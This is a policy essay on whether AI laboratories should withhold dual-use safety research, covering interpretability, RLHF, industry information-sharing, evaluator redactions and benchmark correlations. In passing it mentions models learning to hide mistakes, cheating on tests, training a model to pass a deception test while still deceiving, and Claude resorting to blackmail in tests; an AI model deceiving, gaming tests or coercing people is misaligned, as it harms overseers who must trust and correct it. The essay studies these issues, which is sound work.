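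For outside researchers, though, the delay ends only when somebody publishes. Gross found that new terms from the titles of secret patents stayed rare in other patents and books during the war, then became much more common from 1945. Some inventors may have had the same ideas independently, but if they applied for patents they could have received secrecy orders themselves.

AI laboratories can usually choose to publish. If none of them does, outside evaluators, who depend on good elicitation methods, could still lack a method they need after every large laboratory has found it.

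## The view that it depends on which part of a result is withheld

Laboratories usually decide whether to withhold a single paper, or part of one, rather than a whole research agenda. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Its paper could contain the finding, a recipe for changing the training to prevent this, and a tool that searches a model's internal computations for signs of a hidden mistake. Competitors might want the recipe most, especially if it also makes models more reliable on long tasks. A university group that can't afford to train large models might want the finding and the tool but have no use for the recipe.

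According to this view, whether interpretability or RLHF loses more from secrecy depends on which parts of the work are withheld. Safety research may lose little if a laboratory withholds only the recipe. If it publishes only a summary of the finding, however, outsiders learn that a problem exists but can't look for it in other models.

The view holds only if results within an agenda differ a lot. If nearly all interpretability papers had similar spillover and were about equally useful to other researchers, ranking whole agendas would work well enough.

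Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, came close to stating this view in a comment for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, piece by piece, what computation a model performs. Casper doubted that this was the best category to ask about, because different kinds of interpretability work seemed to have very different implications for safety and for risky capabilities. He also thought worries about basic insights extended to the whole science of machine learning.

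### Inherent and incidental dual use

Whether a laboratory can publish the safety part of a result and hide the rest depends on where the spillover into capabilities comes from. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner argues that alignment research with direct applications is inherently dual-use, because getting an AI system to do what people want is itself a capability, and a very intelligent system that doesn't do what its user wants is useless. His main example is RLHF, which companies mostly use for the purpose its developers intended, getting complicated human preferences into a model. A laboratory couldn't publish the safety part of such a method and withhold the commercial part, because they are the same thing.

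Dual use is incidental when safety work produces a capability gain that it didn't need. Someone might study a model's internal computations to find out why it gives a harmful answer, and notice that part of the model does nothing useful. Developers could use that observation to build a cheaper model, but the explanation of the harmful answer would be just as good without the observation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits several fundamental improvements in models to the study of attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that control which earlier words affect the next one.

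Steiner contrasts inherent dual use with what he calls instrumental dual use, which is harder to separate than a by-product. For example, a researcher may need a model that copes with unusual inputs as one step in a longer alignment plan. Other people can use the improved robustness and ignore the rest of the plan, but withholding the robustness work would also delay the plan.

He finds inherent dual use less worrying than it sounds. If a method for shaping a system's motivations is good enough to make a dangerous system feasible, it is presumably also good enough to help build a safe one. But he sees a gap in this argument, because better alignment of today's models makes it more profitable to build larger ones that plan and act in the world, perhaps before anyone knows how to make those safe. With instrumental work, he worries more about research that creates entirely new capabilities than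 about research that makes existing products 5% better.

Steiner's robustness example also suggests that rediscovery times vary within a field. He counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Many were about tricks for protecting current language models, which other researchers would probably have found soon. Far fewer people were working on the kind of robustness that a much more capable system would need. Steiner guesses that the effective number of competitors there was about ten, so withholding such a result could delay it for much longer. A single *T* for robustness research would therefore average over very different results.

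### Deciding case by case

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* proposes deciding case by case, based mainly on how easily a piece of work advances alignment compared with how much others could use it to advance capabilities. Under this proposal, researchers would first show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish work with low capabilities potential widely.

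The essay describes four levels of circulation:

- a private document sent to a small circle, which usually leaves out newcomers to the field
- a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment
- a paper on a public preprint server, the least that most academics will count as research
- a paper at a major conference, with the widest and most mixed readership

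A post that goes viral can skip several levels at once.

It roughly ranks three kinds of interpretability result by risk. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they could change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probing (training a simple classifier to read a concept from the model's internal activity), seem to carry less. Further examples of something already known, such as another circuit (a small group of connected parts that performs an identifiable job), carry very little. All three belong to one agenda, which gives some support to the view that agendas are too coarse to rank.

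However, the essay also says that interpretability research probably affects capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. For example, researchers want to understand superposition, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity. A breakthrough could make models much easier to interpret, and the essay suggests it might also lead to designs that need perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Under the rule, this result would start in a private document, even though more alignment researchers would want to read it than any other.

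The rule is therefore compatible with the claim that the research most likely to be withheld loses most from secrecy. It compares papers instead of agendas, but if usefulness and spillover rise together, the papers that researchers circulate privately will still tend to be the most useful. Case-by-case decisions do better only where usefulness and spillover do not rise together. For example, Casper said that many techniques that make a model easier to interpret also make it perform slightly worse, so it might be especially important to publish them.

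According to the essay, most of the impact will probably come from a few publications. Researchers who have published five minor results without harm have learned little about what a major one would do, and they can't take the major one back if it goes badly. A good record of case-by-case decisions is therefore hard to interpret, because the people making them may be competent or may not yet have faced a case that mattered.

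Some parts of a result are worth withholding for reasons unrelated to spillover. If researchers publish a test for deception, a developer can train against it and end up with a model that passes but still deceives in ways the test doesn't cover. The essay recommends keeping some evaluations in reserve. A laboratory could describe such a test in general terms and withhold the exact questions. Other researchers would be less able to check the laboratory's results, but the test would remain useful.

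Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought publication rules came too late in the process. If publishing some research would be harmful, he argued, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Steiner mostly agrees, and thinks "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly". On their account, few alignment results worth producing should also be worth hiding. This advice is less helpful to a researcher who discovers only at the end of a project that the work improves capabilities, and Steiner accepts such surprises as a good reason not to publish.

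### Whether the parts come apart

Suppose a paper contains a finding, a recipe and a tool, and publishing each part would add some progress every month to both safety and competitors' capabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Safety progress per month | Competitors' capability progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 5 | 1 |
| Recipe | 2 | 7 |
| Tool | 3 | 2 |
| Whole paper | 10 | 10 |

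If the laboratory withholds the whole paper for a year, it gives up 120 units of safety progress and prevents 120 units of capability progress. If it withholds only the recipe, it gives up 24 units of safety progress and prevents 84 of capability progress, or 3.5 units prevented for each unit given up instead of one.

But the finding may help competitors rebuild the recipe, because they then know which kind of training causes the problem. If they need four months instead of twelve, withholding the recipe prevents only 28 units. Outside researchers still wait the full year if competitors keep their version private.

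Outside researchers may also need the recipe to use the finding fully, for instance to check that changing the training removes the problem. If two of the finding's five monthly units depend on the recipe, withholding it loses another 24 units of safety progress, for a total of 48. The laboratory would then prevent only about 0.6 units of capability progress for each unit of safety progress lost, a worse rate than if it had withheld the whole paper.

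The United States could partly separate one nuclear safety technology, the permissive action link, from its weapons secrets. The link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Early designs were simple enough for the United States to share in the 1960s without revealing how its warheads worked. Later designs, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), were more complex and more closely tied to the weapon itself. Passing on the knowledge needed to use them took detailed exchanges between weapons scientists, which risked exposing secrets. Ding finds that American and Russian scientists managed such cooperation after the Cold War because they had built up trust, while efforts to share with China and Pakistan made much less progress.

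A laboratory can publish a set of test questions without revealing how it trained its model. A training method may be harder to share selectively, since it may work only with particular data, model sizes and settings, and explaining why it works could reveal all of them.

The comparison is imperfect. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but an inherently dual-use method makes a model more valuable even if the laboratory reveals nothing else. On the other hand, practical knowledge is easier to share in AI. Weapons scientists had to meet and work together to pass it on, while an AI laboratory can put much of it into code that others can run without talking to the laboratory.

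### A closed network across organisations

If a laboratory can't separate the parts of a result, it can still choose who receives all of it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares says he would like a network of people from different organisations who share their interpretability results freely with one another and commit not to use them to push the capabilities frontier.

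Soares supports interpretability research, and concedes that sharing it less widely would hinder the field's growth, which he considers important. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would find serious capability improvements before it had learned enough to prevent a catastrophe, and he thought it would need to become private before it found them. He gave much higher priority to keeping direct capabilities research private.

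One reader replied that this underestimates the loss from secrecy, because it treats interpretability only as a search for insights. A small group could perhaps find one big insight in private, but interpretability also produces software, which gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. The reader preferred having capabilities arrive six months sooner, if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily, to a six-month delay without the tools.

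This suggests that tools lose more from private circulation than insights do. That fits poorly with Soares's timing, though, because a tool that many people improve in public could help produce the insights he would want to withhold. A network that closed only at that point would have to stop sharing improvements to software that outsiders already relied on.

Another reader suggested confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and standard ways of communicating at different levels of security. The reader accepted that these measures would reduce research efficiency but saw no alternative that would reduce it less. A contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* who signed as Lucius wanted people to start building such arrangements early, because researchers who waited until they had a dangerous result might lose valuable time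 setting them up.

The commitment not to advance capabilities is easiest to keep when dual use is incidental. Members can use an explanation of harmful answers without using the cheaper model design. By contrast, a company that uses a method like RLHF to make its model behave better also gets a better product, so it would break the commitment by using the network as intended. Members could make an exception for such improvements, but the commitment would then restrain them very little.

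### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The largest AI companies already have a kind of closed network, though for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that its member firms agreed in March 2025 to share.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and data poisoning, which means tampering with training data.
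- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who might attack and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The Forum calls this sharing voluntary and "narrowly scoped". None of the categories covers better training methods or better ways to understand a model. Members might pass on an interpretability result if it revealed a vulnerability, but they haven't publicly promised to share the technique that found it.

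The agreement does separate the parts of a result. A laboratory can tell its competitors that an attack works without explaining how it trained its own model to resist it. The competitors learn that they have a problem, and each works out its own fix. This duplicates some work but protects everyone's commercial secrets.

Little is public about how much members have used the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they shared information in the agreed categories, and mentions collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It says this helped the companies make their systems safer, but does not specify how often they shared, who contributed or what anyone changed as a result. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could help with either legitimate research or a biological or cyber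 attack. Without an outside check, it is hard to tell whether members share information regularly or only occasionally.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one against its owner's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a safety reason to share this information, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and a commercial one, since US officials reportedly estimate that the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year.

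All participants lose when a foreign competitor copies their models, so each gains by warning the others. But a training method that makes one laboratory's model safer and more popular gives that laboratory an advantage over the rest, which it would lose by sharing the method. The Forum's record on jailbreaks and copying is therefore weak evidence that its members would share alignment methods with commercial value.

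The 2025 agreement covers only member firms, which leaves out universities, independent evaluators and many AI companies. The Forum plans a trial with non-members, starting with other companies that build frontier models. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief describes developers voluntarily briefing governments on new capabilities or early findings from internal tests, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. But a government would have trouble asking for a result it didn't know about.

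Other companies have formed a more open group. According to Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, the Open Secure AI Alliance began in July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools. Microsoft belongs to both groups, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the alliance's founders. Nvidia argued for the alliance partly by citing the attack on Hugging Face that month. Safeguards on closed models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it examined more than 17,000 actions with a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face was denied the use of a product rather than a research result, but the case shows how rules that protect a model's owner can leave an outsider without a tool it urgently needs.

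### Which losses a closed network repairs

A network that did share alignment methods would prevent duplicated work. If five laboratories would each spend ten person-years developing the same method, sharing the first success could save up to forty person-years. Sharing would also speed up adoption, because members could use the method in their next models without having to rediscover it.

Studies of secret patents by Gross and by de Rassenfosse and colleagues both found smaller losses among government research contractors than among everyone else, which suggests that approved channels can protect the people who have access to them.

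The earlier invented example of a commercial method had an adoption loss of 6 and a follow-on research loss of 48. If every competitor joined the network and received the method immediately, the adoption loss would disappear. If members also did half of the follow-on research that outsiders would have done, the remaining loss would be 24, all of it in research by people outside the network.

Members could do some of the checking themselves, since competitors have good reason to look for faults in each other's methods, at least before they adopt them. But once they have all trained products with the same method, a serious fault would embarrass every member, and confidentiality rules might stop the one that found it from telling customers. Sharing also removes an accidental benefit of duplicated work, since separate teams that reach the same result without contact give some evidence that it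 is right.

A laboratory can invite outsiders to check a method under contract, though it may redact what they report. It also has to choose the outsiders, and may overlook the person who would have found the fault. Newcomers are especially likely to be overlooked, since trusted circles usually consist of people who already know each other, and others become known mainly by publishing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could tell customers that a model met an agreed standard, but outside researchers couldn't check whether meeting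 it made the model safe unless the body also published its tests and the evidence behind them.

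## Whether restrictions fall on the research with the most spillover

All three views assume that laboratories withhold safety research mainly because of its spillover. But a laboratory may have other reasons, which could lead it to withhold different research.

Suppose a laboratory has three unpublished safety papers. One describes a training method that makes a model more honest and better at long tasks. Another shows how the laboratory divides its computing budget, which would interest competitors but wouldn't improve anyone's model. The last reports that its newest model cheats on tests more often than the old one. If the laboratory feared spillover, it would withhold only the training method. If it wanted to protect its commercial advantage, it would withhold the budget paper as well, and if it feared embarrassment, it would withhold the report on cheating.

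Keeping the training method secret is weak evidence of motive, because someone worried about faster AI progress everywhere and someone worried about losing customers would both want to do it. Decisions about the budget and the cheating are better evidence. If embarrassment explains most restrictions, the agenda most useful to competitors isn't necessarily the one most likely to stay private.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

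To test the assumption, we need to know roughly which areas have the most spillover. *Safetywashing* comes closest to measuring this, though it covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most:

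capabilities scores = *B* × *w*

Here *B* is the table of rescaled results, with one row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights. This gives each model a single number, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

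| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Robustness | ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions | 81.5% |
| | GCG, an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
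| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Misuse | Biosecurity questions | −87.5% |
| | Cybersecurity questions | −86.0% |

A higher safety score always means a safer model, so the negative figure for biosecurity means that more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Scalable oversight is research on supervising models when people can't fully check their work.

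The areas seem to differ in how closely their benchmarks follow capability. Tests of human preferences and scalable oversight look much like capability tests, while most bias tests don't. But robustness and calibration each include one benchmark that closely follows capability and one that doesn't, so the choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of area. Interpretability wasn't tested because it had no well-established benchmarks, and elicitation wasn't tested either.

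Calibration illustrates why we can't use these figures to determine what research in an area does. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also rewards accuracy. RMS calibration error doesn't reward accuracy, and it is zero for both models.

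A researcher could therefore improve a model's calibration without making it more accurate, and Brier scores would still correlate with capability across models. The same could be true of alignment, because MT-Bench scores correlated with training compute (79.8%) about as strongly as with capability. Larger training runs could have raised both without any contribution from alignment research.

A low correlation doesn't prove safety either. A new defence against jailbreaks might include a trick that makes training cheaper, and comparing finished models wouldn't show where the trick came from. To measure spillover directly, someone would have to train the same model with and without a technique and compare the general abilities of the two versions.

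If we use the table as a rough guide anyway, the spillover assumption predicts that laboratories will guard work on human preferences and scalable oversight more closely than work on bias.

### What staff say about publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company was wary about Gemini's reputation and had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors. One thought it now cared more about its products and less about publishing results for the public good.

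Commercial advantage is the motive that best fits the embargo. A method like RLHF would probably count as strategic, but so might a capability paper with no connection to safety. The wariness about Gemini's reputation reflects a wish to avoid embarrassment, which has no particular link to spillover.

Accounts from former OpenAI employees fit the spillover assumption less well. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished, though that alone doesn't show why. A former policy researcher said approval to publish had come to involve more steps over the years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Policy research has almost no capabilities spillover. By contrast, a former member of the technical staff said the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people,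 had mostly been free to publish. Scalable oversight is central to that problem, so going by the figures above, the team's work should have been among the most likely to be restricted.

These are only two people's accounts, and OpenAI has since disbanded the team. But if both are right, the research with less spillover was harder to publish.

A member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The company seemed to weigh the benefit of publishing against dual-use risk and commercial cost, and to give the benefit more weight. Another researcher said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams considered whether a paper was worth the effort. Spillover is only one of several considerations in these decisions.

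Anthropic has also published embarrassing results, including tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Some readers thought the press then punished the company for being open. If other laboratories agree, they have more reason than before to withhold embarrassing results.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Laboratories have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would reveal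 trade secrets or take them to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

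In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it can't make everything relevant to its safety work public, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Concern about malicious actors is a separate motive from the other three.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights, and six of its employees can use Anthropic's internal systems.

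So the rules depend more on the evaluator than on the subject. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. The limits on access do depend partly on the subject. Even METR can't see model architecture, which could be very useful to a competitor. It also can't see customer data or legally privileged information, which have little to do with spillover.

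In a separate study, METR spent about 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other developers speed up.

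Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions more fully in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that releasing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

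This is the clearest example of the spillover motive, because McCandlish treats faster progress elsewhere as a danger in itself. But he also names the commercial motive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. We can't tell from the redactions alone which mattered more. They also concern the causes of AI progress, so they are only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would treat a new alignment technique.

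Embarrassment explains less about the restrictions here, because METR was able to publish two statements that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. It also published the estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

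The redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers know that METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, but can't judge its reasons. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this matters because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator can't just run a standard test and announce the result. If the evidence stays private, other people can't help work out what a good test would be.

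Other redactions have been less important. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, the published report omitted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said none of these omissions affected the conclusions. A competitor could use long reasoning extracts to help train a model, but presumably not the context about an interim report.

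Evaluators may also hold back in ways that don't involve redaction. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. They stood by their findings. But if an evaluator softens a sentence to keep its access, the change protects the company from embarrassment and would not show up in a count of redactions.

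### Capability figures that OpenAI published for safety

Spillover and commercial advantage do not always decide what laboratories keep secret. Laboratories usually withhold detailed measurements of their progress, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

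The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of data. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability given to the correct first token, and so on for *n* tokens. Lower scores are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing important results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

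Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know which. The acceleration may be partly a measurement artefact, since the test data are a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code.

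Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Laboratories need a shared measure to agree on such limits, so publishing the figures was a step towards his safety proposal.

The disclosure could still have some spillover. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as evidence that a leading laboratory was still getting gains from pretraining. A competitor that had begun to doubt those gains might now spend more on pretraining. But the competitor can't learn from a score how to improve its own model. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, an explanation too general to copy.

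OpenAI also had less to lose from publishing these figures than the word "secret" suggests. They show its models improving quickly, which investors would like to hear, so we can't infer from their publication that OpenAI would publish an embarrassing measurement as readily.

Outsiders learned roughly how fast models at both OpenAI and Anthropic were improving, but not which methods were responsible. This fits the view that some parts of a result are more likely to be withheld than others. But Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI and Google have released internal data on how they use AI in research, while Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed. Such data would presumably have similar spillover at all three companies, so differences between the companies must also affect what they release.

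Others soon asked Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin argued OpenAI's decision to publish proved the numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, because publishing a score might harm one company more than another, for instance if it revealed an unexpected lead or an expensive failure. Microsoft did follow OpenAI, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data.

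### Legal limits on disclosure

Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which US securities law makes new disclosures risky. As thezvi points out, investors could ask why an important figure hadn't appeared in the documents the company filed before the sale. Microsoft is also a listed company but wasn't in the same position. This kind of restriction depends on what matters to investors and when a company sold its shares, so it could delay a figure that would never improve a model.

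Controls on work with foreign partners don't follow spillover closely either. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics who want to work with someone in a rival state usually have to consult export-control lists, check sanctions lists, look for military links and assess whether others could misuse the research. Few of these checks deal with the details of the technology, so a researcher might pass them all and still share a training method that would improve the partner's models.

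The secrecy orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied are a stronger legal control, but they cover only inventions in patent applications. A laboratory that relies on keeping its method secret does not need to apply for a patent.

### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues come closest to rating exposure by research area. They considered four areas of AI safety in which rival states might cooperate, and judged each against four risks:

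| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a rival a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most work | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, especially about hardware | Hidden flaws that let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal if both sides know the material | Avoidable | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
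| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible through elicitation techniques | Depends on the subject | Low for shared test data, higher for joint testing |

Verification here means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written rules and good practices. The paper rates these two areas as easier to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations. These ratings are reasoned judgements, and the paper has no data on how often anyone withheld work in each area.

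The restrictions seen so far match part of this order. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are protocols, while evaluation reports have led to the disputes described above. Verification is less clear, because research on methods for checking a claim about computing power might be easy to share, but using those methods could reveal the compute information that Anthropic calls commercially sensitive. Infrastructure is also mixed. According to the paper, sharing computing resources is riskier than sharing evaluation software. An international network of government safety institutes has already used software from two of its members in a joint test.

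Spillover explains only some of the ratings. Evaluations are among the harder areas to share because they can reveal sensitive information or give a rival access to important systems, even though they rarely improve AI directly. Elicitation techniques are an exception, since a rival could use them directly to get more out of its own models, and the paper calls sharing them potentially "particularly sensitive" for that reason. Its example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models.

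Bucknall and colleagues don't rate RLHF or interpretability, so their paper can't be used to rank the three agendas, but it can be compared with *Safetywashing* on narrower topics. In *Safetywashing*, bias tests mostly had low correlations with capability, and Bucknall and colleagues also consider evaluations of biased content relatively safe to share. Safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge fell as capability rose, so a laboratory couldn't improve them simply by building a stronger model. But a government would still have good reason to keep some of those tests secret, because the questions themselves might help someone build a weapon.

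## Training from human feedback: what spread, and what withholding would have cost

RLHF is the easiest of the three agendas to study. Its developers published the method but left out many practical details, so we can see how long other people took to work them out.

### How the training works

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers from people. They then train it in three steps.

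1. They collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
2. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the answers people preferred score higher.
3. They use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting point.

The reward model converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. The conversion uses the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small, on average, across all the comparisons:

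loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

Here *r* is the score. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

The last step looks for answers that make this quantity large:

*r*(answer) − *β* × log(*p*(answer) / *p*₀(answer))

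The language model gives the answer with probability *p* now and gave it with probability *p*₀ before this step, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely and *β* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. If raters tend to like confident answers, for example, the language model could raise its score by sounding confident even when it is wrong. Pushing the score up until the answers get worse is called over-optimisation.

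### From video games to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, tested training from human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a short description of a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better clip. With about an hour of human time, the system learned new behaviours such as a backflip, which most people can recognise when it is done well but which would be hard to reward with a formula. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

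Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and about 73% of the time to those of a version trained only to imitate the example answers. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

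InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, though no less biased. On tasks where the answer should have used only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These gains took little computing compared with training the original model. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60, or about 1.6% as much. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than making them a hundred times larger.

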